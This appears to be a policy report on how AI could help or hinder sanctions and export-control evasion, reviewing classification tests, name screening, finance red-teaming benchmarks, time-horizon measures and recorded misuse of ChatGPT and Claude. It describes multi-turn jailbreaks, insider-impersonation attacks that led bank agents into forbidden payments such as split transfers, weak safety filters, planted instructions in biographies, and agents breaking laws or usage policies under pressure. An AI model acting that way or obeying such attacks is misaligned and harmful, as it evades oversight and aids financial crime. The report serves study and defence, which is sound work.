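*Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tested Claude Opus 4.8, equipped with a tool for looking up the regulations, on a handful of export classifications. The model combined definitions from different parts of the rules, converted units correctly and recognised an Nvidia Vera Rubin board from a photograph alone. It also relied on hints, at one point noting that the figures in a question matched the thresholds in a particular code.

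IAPS calls the results promising but gives no error rate. It recommends a benchmark that uses manufacturers' datasheets, includes irrelevant details and rare items, and tests models from several companies. It also argues that checking a classification takes as much work as making one, so a model would save labour only if it were as reliable as a licensing officer. That may be too strict, because an officer could quickly confirm that a chip meets the thresholds in a suggested code, though ruling out all the other codes would take longer. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is developing a tool called Assisted Export Control Compliance that keeps a person involved in the decision.

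Choosing a customs tariff code is the closest task to export-control classification that has a measured error rate. *ATLAS* (2025) presents a benchmark for this task and a specialised model that got all ten digits of the code right only 40 percent of the time. Tariff codes and export-control codes classify goods for different purposes, and models have improved since September 2025, so this figure is weak evidence of how often a current model would misclassify an AI chip.

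Better classification would have done little to stop the smuggling schemes in the court records. Greg Lui's packing list correctly indicated that the servers held controlled chips, but the stated end user was allegedly false. In Operation Gatekeeper, the export filings described the chips as adapters, so even a perfect classifier would have returned the code for an adapter. A model that recognised hardware from photographs could be more useful, because an inspector who opened a crate could use it to check the contents against the declaration. IAPS did not test whether models could recognise hardware this way or detect a false label.

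### Adaptive evaders and unlisted companies

Test designers choose how the names are altered, and no evader adapts to the results. A detection rate for altered names is therefore an average over the alterations they chose. An evader who learned which kinds of change a particular bank missed would be detected less often. Smith and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate evasion from what their benchmark measures. Their pairs also had to share some feature before an analyst saw them, so the benchmark contains few or no examples of someone who had changed every detail.

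In *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering Project Report*, Gosland, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe artificial bank transactions that the FCA and its partners created to test detection software. The data can include only laundering patterns that experts already know about. Gosland and colleagues warn that firms might tune their systems to find those patterns without getting better at finding others. A bank could likewise adjust its name matching to pass a regulator's test without getting better at matching names outside the test.

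A new company that appears on no list is a bigger problem. Suppose the bank with a million customers also has ten unlisted front companies, all with new directors and controlled by sanctioned people. Name matching would flag each one only by accident, at the same 1 percent rate as any innocent customer, and an analyst comparing names and dates would find no match and clear it. The bank would then catch 7.5 of its 20 sanctioned customers, or less than 40 percent. Even perfect name matching would catch only half.

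According to the FCA, some firms add ownership data and their own lists of suspicious intermediaries to their screening. Language models could help by searching company registers and news reports for links to sanctioned people. But a new company has little public history, and its owner may have written most of it. OpenSanctions also expects that someone will eventually hide instructions for AI models in an official biography, which would give attackers another way to target a bank.

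### Whether AI helps screeners or evaders more

AI probably helps screeners more than it helps people and companies already on a list. When alerts take less work to review, a bank can lower its matching threshold. Suppose the bank in the example did this and flagged nine of its ten listed customers, but false alerts rose to 50,000. If a model passed on 4 percent of the false alerts and wrongly cleared 2 percent of the true ones, analysts would receive about 2,000 false alerts and 8.8 true ones. They would find more listed customers than before with a fifth of the work. Huyut's models used roughly 700 tokens per alert, so the whole batch would take about 35 million, a modest amount for a bank.

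These error rates come from different tests, and a lower threshold would bring in harder cases. But the models could do much worse, wrongly clearing up to a sixth of the true alerts, before the bank caught fewer listed customers than it did originally.

An AI agent could produce many versions of a listed person's name, but these would be of limited use because a bank also asks for identity documents when it opens an account, and the name has to match them. For most evaders, a better option is to use a company that has never been on a list, and an agent could help with that company's applications and correspondence. Better name matching does not offset that help.

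Screeners may also be slow to adopt available tools. OpenSanctions reports that most compliance teams are still deciding whether to use language models at all, and the FCA found firms relying on old vendor settings that nobody had reviewed. A bank has to test a new system, document it and explain it to a regulator, while an evader can start using a new model on the day it comes out. From July 2027, EU rules will also require "meaningful human intervention" in certain automated customer decisions, which may limit how many alerts a model can clear alone.

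## Benchmarks of AI agents on financial crime and legal compliance

Running a front company takes hundreds of decisions, each of which has to be consistent with the earlier ones, while comparing two names takes only one. Several research groups have published benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) for longer work in finance and law. They measure whether a model refuses to help with financial crime, whether an agent breaks the law while doing an ordinary job, whether an outsider can talk a bank's agent into a forbidden payment, and whether an agent can trace stolen money. No agent in these benchmarks tries to get a shipment or a payment past a compliance officer, so the results are only indirect evidence about evasion.

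### Requests for help with financial crime

*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) introduces FinRedTeamBench, a benchmark of 989 prompts designed to get a model to assist with financial misconduct. It includes 29 prompts on sanctions evasion and similar numbers on money laundering, insider trading and document fraud. Three other models judge each answer, which counts as harmful if at least two find that it contains instructions someone could act on.

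Nine fairly small models gave harmful answers to between 53 and 92 percent of the prompts on the first attempt. When a model refused, an attacking model used the judges' comments to rewrite the request and tried again, for up to five rounds in all. By the fifth round, the rates had risen to between 80 and 99.5 percent.

These rates are cumulative, so they cannot fall from one round to the next. The share of remaining refusals that each round overcame is more informative. It was between a third and just over half for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, the most cautious model on the first attempt, but only 14 to 21 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Nemotron gave harmful answers slightly less often than Qwen on the first attempt (53 against 59 percent) but much more often by the fifth round (96 against 80 percent), so a single-prompt test would have wrongly ranked it as the safer of the two.

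The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) told these models to explain financial crimes without moral judgement, so the rates do not describe how they behave by default. Dimino and colleagues give no separate figure for sanctions evasion. With only 29 prompts, a measured rate of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also found that models gave in to harmful requests over several turns. Its benchmark, CNFinBench, contains 11,947 single questions and 321 four-turn dialogues in which another model plays an attacker. GPT-5 scored 98.8 and 99.9 out of 100 on two tasks of single harmful requests, but 44.6 on dialogues in which the attacker posed as an engineer or colleague at the firm.

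Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because each dialogue starts with 100 points and loses some for every violation. But GPT-5 scored 95.3 on another set of dialogues, in which the attacker tried to distort its financial judgement, so length alone did not cause the drop. The violation counts for each turn are better evidence. Across all models, the average in the insider dialogues rose from 0.25 in the first turn to 0.95 in the second and 1.40 in the fourth.

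A benchmark made of openly criminal requests would miss much of an evasion scheme, however long its dialogues, because most of the steps look lawful on their own. Writing a company website, translating a purchase order and answering a supplier's question are ordinary office tasks. A model given only one of them has little reason to refuse, and its refusal rate would not measure how much it had helped the scheme.

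### The gap between refusal and capability

CNFinBench measured both safety and practical skill, and models' scores on the two often diverged. ICE-INTERN-full-7B, a small finance model, scored 80.8 and 90.8 on the safety tasks that used single harmful requests, compared with 68.1 and 78.6 for GPT-4o. But the small model scored only 0.5 on calling software tools and zero on planning a sequence of steps, where GPT-4o scored 82.7 and 66.9. The small model probably looked safe because it could do very little.

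GPT-5 had nearly perfect scores on the same safety tasks and was also one of the best models at calling tools and planning, so anyone who got past its refusals would have had a capable assistant. The refusal rate matters even less for an open-weight model, because users can download it and retrain it to refuse less often.

A high rate of harmful answers is equally weak evidence of capability. Nobody checked whether the advice in the FinRedTeamBench answers would work, so the judges could count a confident, detailed and wrong account of how banks screen payments as harmful. Dimino and colleagues' severity score also does not test whether the advice is correct, or whether it would tell an experienced broker anything new. It weights each harmful answer at a third, two thirds or one, depending on how detailed and dangerous the judges consider it, and reduces the weight by up to a fifth if the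 answer includes a legal or ethical disclaimer. It also gives credit for safe alternatives and takes off points when the judges disagree.

### Breaking the law during ordinary work

An agent may also break the law without anyone asking it to. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Müller and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens when agents working for organisations in the EU receive harmless requests. The researchers wrote 60 requests and expanded them to 600 by machine. The requests cover data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct, but not sanctions or export controls. An agent can carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully, and the researchers compared the settings it passed to its tools with a list of unlawful ones.

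Of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted lawfully most often, in 55.3 percent of the trials that were counted. Qwen3 14B did so least often, at 38.1 percent, though the two models' confidence intervals overlap slightly. The researchers excluded every trial in which an agent did not use the expected tool, so refusing or asking a question first did not count as lawful behavior. In one category, only about 30 percent of trials remained. Adding the text of the relevant laws to the system prompt made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model they tested this way.

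Legal instructions helped more in LARA, a simulator from the Aithos Foundation in which agents read email, manage customer records and make phone calls. Each of its ten scenarios involves a provision of the EU's AI Act or data-protection law. The foundation's *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) reports that average legal compliance rose from 31 to 44 percent when the system prompt included the law, an order to follow it and examples of the breaches to avoid. The best model reached about 70 percent.

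The foundation also compared the agents' behaviour with their makers' usage policies. Claude Opus 4.8 broke Anthropic's policy in 2 percent of runs, while Grok 4.3 broke its maker's policy in 79 percent. Nine of the 16 models broke their makers' policies in most runs. These rates measure policy violations, not illegal behaviour, and some policies forbid more than others. Most of the policies restrict how customers may use a model and don't cover how the model itself will behave. A compliance lawyer helped check the legal results, but the policy figures come from AI judges whose verdicts were not checked.

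One reader called the title misleading because the company using the agent orders the illegal act in every scenario. This makes the results more relevant to the study of evasion, since an evader would also give an agent illegal orders. But the orders in LARA resemble everyday business. In one scenario, an executive asks an assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. A model that agrees to this might still refuse to invent an end user for a shipment of servers.

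*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces MAC-Bench, which tests how agents behave under pressure from a superior. AI agents turned laws and technical standards into 847 checkable rules and built simulated offices with databases and file systems. Twelve models then worked in teams of agents on tasks that were easier to finish by breaking the rules, under orders from a superior with an urgent deadline.

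GPT-5 completed 98.2 percent of its tasks but scored 35.2 percent for compliance. Claude 3 had the highest compliance score, 52.1 percent, and completed 91.4 percent of its tasks. The compliance score is one minus the average share of applicable rules that the agents broke, with serious rules counting for more, so it is not the percentage of tasks in which an agent followed the rules. Without the pressure, GPT-5 scored 99.1 percent.

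The five models with published results scored between 12 and 40 percent in finance scenarios. Zhao and colleagues list mainly data-protection laws, the EU's AI Act and computer-security standards as sources for their rules, so these scenarios may not involve sanctions.

How the agents worked together affected compliance about as much as which model they used. GPT-4o scored 72.1 percent for compliance as a single agent and 38.5 percent in a hierarchical team, a gap of 34 percentage points, which is as large as the one between the best and worst of the 12 models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents with narrow subtasks lose track of the overall rules. The Gatekeeper smuggling network in Houston allegedly divided its work similarly, and at least one of the people relabelling chips did not know who the customer was. An evaluation that tested only single agents could therefore make a model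 look more law-abiding than it would be in practice.

A low compliance score suggests that a model puts finishing the job ahead of the rules, which could make it more willing to work for an evader. It is weak evidence of whether the model would be good at the work, because persuading a compliance officer that a new company needs 200 servers takes considerable skill that skipping a consent check does not. High scores would mostly be reassuring about honest firms, since an exporter whose own agent follows procedure under pressure is less likely to ship an order with unresolved red flags when a sales manager is in a hurry.

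### Talking a bank's agent into a forbidden payment

Banks and other financial firms have begun to give agents some authority over transactions, and an evader could try to manipulate those agents. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests such manipulation in 31 simulated workplaces where an agent can change records, approve loans or send money. It covers 107 ways an agent could break a rule and uses eight techniques to try to induce each one, for a total of 856 attacks. An attack succeeds only if the agent takes the forbidden action, not if it merely says it will. The table shows results for six of the ten models tested.

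| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses exploited by at least one technique |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

An attacker can try more than one technique, so the right-hand column is the better guide to a bank's exposure. If the eight techniques had succeeded independently against Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one would have worked on about 43 percent of the weaknesses. The actual figure was 26 percent, so the successes clustered on particular weaknesses. A bank that tested its agent thoroughly could concentrate on fixing those, but an attacker who found one could probably use it again.

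In one scenario from Yang and colleagues, the agent works as a compliance officer reviewing international transfers. It can check sanctions lists, compare trade documents, and send or reject payments. One of the failures they tested is sending a payment after the sanctions check returns a match. They publish no overall success rate for this scenario, and their average for compliance tasks excludes it because they classify it under securities. They report that one attack, which persuaded the agent to split a large transfer into smaller ones, succeeded every time.

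They also tested three ready-made filters for detecting attacks. Llama Guard 4 caught 61 percent of attacks but also flagged 30 percent of legitimate requests. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 22 percent of attacks and flagged 12 percent of legitimate requests. Llama Guard 3 did worse than random guessing because it flagged a higher share of legitimate requests (44 percent) than of attacks (37 percent).

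Llama Guard 4's false alarms would overwhelm a bank. If one request in a thousand were an attack, then out of 100,000 requests it would catch 61 of the 100 attacks and stop nearly 30,000 legitimate requests.

In the transfer scenario, the agent's payment tool has an option to override the sanctions check. A bank could remove that option and have the payment system refuse any transfer with an unresolved match, which would probably help more than a better filter. Persuading the agent to ignore the match would then not get the transfer through, although the agent might still accept a false explanation of who the customer was.

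A high attack success rate means a bank relying on that model would be easier to deceive. It is not evidence that an AI agent could carry out the deception, because people designed the original attacks and checked the variants that models produced. In some attacks, the attacker poses as a colleague or senior manager, which an outside customer may be unable to do. The models tested are roughly a year old or older, so current ones may resist attacks better.

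### Tracing stolen cryptocurrency

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can help investigators trace money laundering, using 24 cryptocurrency incidents between 2018 and 2025. An agent starts with a few known transfers and searches the surrounding records on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger, for other transfers in the same laundering operation. The cases contain about five million records in total.

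GPT-6 Astra averaged 80.8 percent precision and 59.7 percent recall across the cases, but its recall was below 2 percent in the three largest. In the ByBit theft, the agent identified about 2,000 of the 199,518 relevant transfers.

The average gives small and large cases the same weight. The three largest of the 24 cases contain 98 percent of the relevant transfers, and the agent found only 1.7 percent of the relevant transfers across all 24, based on the sum of the published counts.

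Part of the reason may be that the agent had at most 50 rounds of queries for each case. In the ByBit case, it saw only 2.2 percent of the relevant transfers before it stopped. It might have done better with more rounds, but keeping track of evidence was also a problem. When Fu and colleagues ran the ByBit case with several models, GPT-5.6 Sol saw slightly more of the relevant transfers than GPT-6 Astra but included less than 5 percent of them in its final answer, compared with 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

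The agent could also flag far too many addresses. In the Bitpoint case, it found 94 percent of the relevant transfers, but only about 1 percent of the addresses it named belonged to the case, according to the benchmark's labels.

High scores on this benchmark would show that agents can trace money on a public ledger after the fact. They would not show that agents can hide money, or that they can trace it through bank accounts, where an investigator has to obtain records from each bank, often in several countries. The low recall in the ByBit case is also a poor guide to a launderer's chances, because investigators do not need every transfer and may need only the few that lead to an exchange willing to freeze the funds.

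### Long tasks and other people's suspicion

Most of these specialised benchmarks cannot keep up with the rapid rise in general measures of how long an agent can work. The best known of these measures is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation organisation METR that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

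The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The latest figure would then fall anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

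The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

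Even a 12-hour time horizon would cover most of the individual desk jobs in the smuggling cases. A person might spend an afternoon on a seller's questionnaire, or a few days on a website and a set of company accounts, which an agent could do in parts. The time needed for the paperwork probably no longer limits an agent. The time horizon does not measure whether a seller or a bank would believe the paperwork.

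According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's tasks are "cleaner" than real work because most jobs involve other people and have results that no program can score. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

Newer tests of judgement had similar results. METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

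How developers train models may explain the difference. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer and reward the model for correct ones. An agent writing to a compliance officer gets much poorer feedback, because a suspicious officer may stop replying or may keep the conversation going while telling the authorities.

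A 50 percent success rate is also less useful when other people can end a scheme after one failure. A programmer whose code fails a test can correct it and run the test again. Retrying was almost as easy in the shell-company experiments, where a buyer could write to the next firm on the list, so a 50 percent success rate would be more than enough there. But if a scheme has to satisfy a seller, a freight forwarder, a bank and an inspector, any of whom can end it, a 50 percent chance with each means it would succeed only once in 16 attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need an 84 percent chance with each.

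Time horizons measure tasks in hours of work, but a scheme can last months. The Super Micro defendants allegedly had to account for the same servers to the company's auditors in August 2025 and to the Commerce Department that December. An agent in a similar position would have to remember what it had told each person and notice when a new fact contradicted it. A benchmark task that takes a person 27 hours of uninterrupted work does not test this.

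None of this proves that agents would be bad at deceiving people. An agent that answers a questionnaire needs to sound like an ordinary customer, which does not require original ideas or good judgement about philosophy, and models have been trained on a great deal of routine business correspondence. The time horizon could overestimate an agent's chances of deceiving a careful bank and underestimate its chances with a seller who wants the commission.

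## Recorded use of AI by sanctioned states and their networks

People working for North Korea and Russia already use AI models to evade sanctions and export controls. AI companies have caught some of them and published accounts of what they asked the models to do. Most of the requests were for office work, such as writing job applications, finding suppliers and programming. Some experts expect much more, including agents that run networks of front companies with little human help, but nobody appears to have documented a network run this way.

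### How North Korea earns money from remote jobs

The best-documented users are North Korean IT workers. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, traces their scheme to 2017, when the UN Security Council told all countries to send North Korean workers home by December 2019. The pandemic then cut off more of the regime's income, and the regime turned to remote work. Thousands of North Koreans, mostly living in China, Russia and Southeast Asia, took programming jobs with foreign companies under false identities. US officials estimated in 2022 that one worker could earn up to $300,000 a year. Together, the workers may earn as much as $600 million a year, according to Fortune (2025).

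A North Korean worker applies for a job under an American's identity, which may be stolen. The employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice connects it so that the worker can use it from abroad. Sanctions screening is unlikely to catch the worker, because the name on the payroll is not on any sanctions list. The employer may still be liable for violating US sanctions on North Korea.

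Christina Chapman kept such laptops at her home in Arizona. Agents who raided it in 2023 found 90 of them, arranged to show which worker each was for (Gerut, 2025). The workers had sought jobs at 309 companies and earned $17.1 million. Tsui reports that the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans. The Justice Department said the money went to both Chapman and North Korea. She pleaded guilty in February 2025, and a judge sentenced her that July to 102 months in prison, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

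The judge ordered Chapman to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged the North Koreans, which is about 1 percent of what the employers paid. AI could not have taken delivery of the laptops, but hiring a person willing to do it evidently cost little.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the workers probably got many of these jobs without a language model. Any estimate of what AI adds has to account for the scheme already being fairly successful before then.

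### What the workers asked AI to do

AI companies have since recorded North Korean workers, or people who behave like them, using models at every stage of the scheme. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes two groups of ChatGPT users, organisers and apparent contractors. The organisers tried to automatically generate résumés from job descriptions and fictional personas, and looked into building software to track job applications. They also drafted advertisements for contractors and text about recruiting Americans to receive laptops. The apparent contractors, some of whom may have been in Africa, used ChatGPT to complete job applications and to write to the organisers about their pay.

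OpenAI could not establish the users' nationality or location. It suspected a North Korean connection because their behaviour matched what other investigators had described. It also could not tell whether anyone had got a job this way.

Anthropic (2025) was more confident that its users were North Korean. It reported that 61 percent of their activity on its model, Claude, was building the visible parts of websites and apps, 29 percent was other programming, and 10 percent was preparing for interviews. About 80 percent of the activity was consistent with the user already having a job.

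Most of the recorded help was with ordinary programming for an employer, so a model that refused every request to invent a career history would still have given these users most of that help.

Anthropic concluded that the workers could not write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without AI, and that North Korea therefore no longer needed to give them years of elite technical training. Some of the requests support this, since users needed help opening Outlook and understanding a smiley, judging by the examples Anthropic reconstructed. But Anthropic could study only people who used Claude enough to leave a record. A North Korean programmer who could do the job unaided would have asked for less help and might not appear in the data. Many competent programmers also use a model for routine work.

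Anthropic also thought that each worker could probably hold several jobs at once with AI's help, though it did not count any jobs. This has become more plausible since mid-2025, because models can now finish much longer programming tasks. But employers have the same models, so they may hire fewer remote programmers.

### A procurement office in Moscow

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the recorded case closest to chip smuggling. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for dual-use goods, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The goods included German magnetometers, several thousand space-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrew.

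Claude helped the manager find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong that could obtain European products, and drafted requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian. The emails presented the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation. Claude also analysed an existing grey-import route and its costs at each step. Browser agents collected prices from online marketplaces, with links for about 40 items per tender, and the system copied the results into the manager's project-management tools.

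All this replaced much of a procurement clerk's work, but a person still chose the goods and reported to a director. The cover story was flawed because the emails asked for delivery to Russia without naming the end user. A careful European manufacturer would have noticed this, though a Chinese distributor might have had less reason to object.

The manager mentioned an order that had already shipped, but Anthropic does not confirm that any of the goods arrived. Anthropic banned the account and noted that such activity is hard to identify because each request for a quote or a supplier's details looks ordinary by itself. In this case, however, the manager also had Claude write briefings for the director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

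### Deepfakes and identity checks

Sanctioned users may also have to prove who they are, and AI can produce deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio of a person. In November 2024, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert about deepfakes. Arnold quotes its main finding, that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes in fraud schemes since 2023. Criminals often altered or created identity documents to get past verification.

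The alert concerns fraud in general and does not establish how often sanctions evaders use deepfakes. The reports also record banks' suspicions, so part of the increase could come from staff becoming more aware of deepfakes, and the figures would not include fakes that no one detected.

The FBI linked the technique to North Korea two months later. *Beware the Robots*, a 2025 RUSI commentary by Arnold, quotes FBI guidance that the country's IT workers had used face-swapping software in video job interviews.

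In a more recent case, Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking criminal had lured people to imitation verification websites. The victims completed a real identity check, and the criminal took over the verified session. Deepfake detection software would not have caught this, because the person on camera was real. The criminal wanted money and had no known link to a sanctioned state, but a sanctioned network could use accounts obtained in the same way.

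### Arnold's predictions and the evidence for them

From 2019 to 2021, Arnold served on the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Research for the RUSI paper ran from June to November 2025, before Anthropic published the Moscow case, and consisted of interviews with AI experts, informal discussions, and a review of official reports and other literature. Arnold ran no experiments, and the paper's forecasts assume that AI use will keep growing.

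Arnold distinguishes AI-assisted evasion, in which a model helps with particular tasks, from AI-enabled evasion, in which models run an entire scheme autonomously. By these definitions, the North Korean workers and the Moscow manager both engaged in AI-assisted evasion. Arnold also uses "AI-enabled" more loosely, for instance when describing the North Koreans' fake résumés.

The table compares Arnold's main claims with the evidence for them.

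| Claim | Recorded evidence | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean workers use AI to get and keep jobs | Accounts found by OpenAI and Anthropic; FBI guidance | How many jobs they owe to AI |
| AI can mass-produce forged documents | Suspected deepfakes in bank fraud; older North Korean forgeries | That sanctions evaders already do this on a large scale |
| AI can create and manage shell-company networks | No sanctions case cited | That the companies would get bank accounts and escape notice |
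| AI can adapt cryptocurrency laundering to avoid detection | Reports on cryptocurrency fraud | That sanctioned states have such a system |
| Evaders use AI to find weak points in screening | No case cited | That it has begun, as Arnold states in the summary; the main text has only "could feasibly" |
| Agents can keep a network running after arrests | No case cited | That software could replace the people who were arrested |

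Arnold's claim about forged documents combines two kinds of evidence. North Korea has long used false ship registrations, and one North Korean used fake passports to run hotels and casinos in Cambodia. Criminals have also begun using AI to forge identity documents for bank fraud. Sanctions evaders could easily do the same, but Arnold cites no end-user certificate or shipping document known to be AI-generated.

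Arnold argues that evasion networks have too few people to manage all the paperwork for their shell companies, and that their mistakes expose them. For example, errors in the registration of a ship called the *Koti* led UN investigators to evasion networks they had not known about. An agent that kept the records of hundreds of companies consistent would leave fewer such clues.

In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, which did not involve sanctions, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles and talk to at least 25,000 people through them during two weeks in April. The case shows that software can maintain thousands of invented people at once. It is only partial evidence about sanctions evasion, because the studio still hired real people for video calls and its customers did not ask for company accounts or proof of ownership.

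The other case suggests that an automated network can still leave detectable patterns. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 news websites that looked independent. Anthropic linked the sites because the agency had registered their web addresses within ten weeks and hosted them on shared infrastructure. An agent could avoid such an obvious pattern, but perhaps only if its operator thought of doing so.

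Sanctions evaders who wanted to probe a bank's screening with AI might copy a method hackers use. Anthropic found Russian-speaking spies using agents to check whether security products detected their malicious software and, if so, to rebuild it until it went undetected. Hackers can often run such tests privately, as many times as they like, but evaders would have to send the bank applications or payments, each of which could arouse suspicion.

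Arnold's claim that agent networks could survive arrests is most convincing for entirely digital work, such as moving cryptocurrency between wallets. Copying an AI agent would not have replaced the 90 laptops in Chapman's house, so her employers would have had to find another host, and perhaps new jobs for the workers whose laptops investigators had found.

### Faster versions of old methods

Arnold expects AI, at least in the short term, to speed up known methods of evasion more than it creates new ones, because evaders will still need intermediaries, secretive jurisdictions and complicated ownership structures. The recorded cases fit this view, since the North Koreans held remote jobs before chatbots were available to them and the Moscow manager used an existing grey-import route.

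AI companies have seen the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users who added AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. By May, the group was describing AI use as "industrial-scale". Both editions are mainly about hacking, so they are only indirect evidence about front companies and procurement.

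*THE OFFLINE TURN*, by the blogger cyberwarrior76, reports that Microsoft also sees AI as removing technical obstacles while people still choose the aims, targets and timing. The blogger argues that AI helps North Korea's least skilled workers most, and cites a campaign that took about $12 million in three months although its operators could not write code without AI. This account is second-hand but consistent with what Anthropic found among the IT workers.

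In the RUSI paper, Arnold also calls AI-enabled evasion a "fundamental disruption". This could be true even if the methods are old, provided there are more forged documents and new companies than banks and customs officers can check by hand. Arnold does not estimate how large an increase that would take. FATF was more cautious in June 2025, when it found too few case studies to draw conclusions about AI.

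### Why the record is incomplete

AI companies can observe only their own users. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* acknowledges that the company is only one part of the AI world, and a 2026 edition adds that people may use different models at different stages of an operation. An evader could write emails with one AI company's model and a firm's financial accounts with another's, and neither AI company would see the whole scheme.

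The companies also may not know who their users are. The Moscow manager used a VPN, which hides a user's location, to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind a different reselling platform, its operator returned within days.

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no record with an AI company. cyberwarrior76 expects this practice to spread beyond Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group. Evaders have obvious reasons to adopt it, since the models are free, nobody can ban them, and writing to suppliers does not require the best model.

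The published cases are also a selective sample. Anthropic describes the cases in its 2026 report as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. In 2025, it found North Korean users partly through public reporting by others, so its cases were more likely to include workers who had already been exposed. The number of published cases is therefore a poor measure of how many evaders use AI.

Prosecutors can trace shipments and payments, but they may learn about AI use only from a seized device, a witness or an AI company's records. Public accounts of the seven chip-smuggling cases, which mostly predate capable agents, mention no AI tools. An AI company may have a record of every request a user made but not know whether any goods arrived.

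Relying on AI can also make evaders easier to catch. OpenAI found that the suspected North Korean workers had revealed each stage of their work by using ChatGPT throughout, and it shared what it learned with other companies and the authorities. Evaders who read about such cases may switch to models that leave no record others can see. If AI companies publish fewer cases, it will be hard to tell whether evaders have stopped using AI or become more careful.

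## What an evaluation of evasion capacity should test

No existing benchmark requires an agent to convince a seller and a bank that a front company is an ordinary customer. The test proposed below would. Most of its parts come from trials that researchers have run in biology, cybersecurity and fraud since 2025.

The closest precedent is a set of fraud scenarios from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026). Each scenario has versions for people without technical skills, skilled individuals and organised groups. AISI ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 models. It scored the answers on whether someone could use them directly in a fraud and whether they gathered information better than a basic web search. Law-enforcement experts helped write the scoring rules.

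Similar rules would suit the paperwork in an evasion scheme, but they would not show whether anyone believed it.

### Five abilities

The table lists five abilities that the court and enforcement records suggest an evader needs.

| Ability | What the test would present | What the evaluator would record |
|---|---|---|
| Working out which rule applies | A rulebook with several products, customers and destinations | Correct answers and time taken |
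| Keeping one account consistent | Questions about the same order from different people over several weeks | Contradictions between answers |
| Answering a suspicious compliance officer | Follow-up questions about gaps in the file | Whether the officer approves, asks again, refuses or reports |
| Coordinating several parties | A seller, a freight forwarder and a bank that need different information | Missed deadlines and misdirected messages |
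| Recognising when a human or physical step is needed | A request that no email can satisfy, such as a site visit | Whether the participant asks for a person or pretends the step has happened |

Each participant should run one whole scheme, and the evaluator can score the five abilities from the record afterwards. Testing each ability separately would need few resources and would help explain why a scheme failed, but it would miss mistakes that arise only when a participant uses the abilities together, such as telling a bank something in the third week that contradicts what the seller heard in the first.

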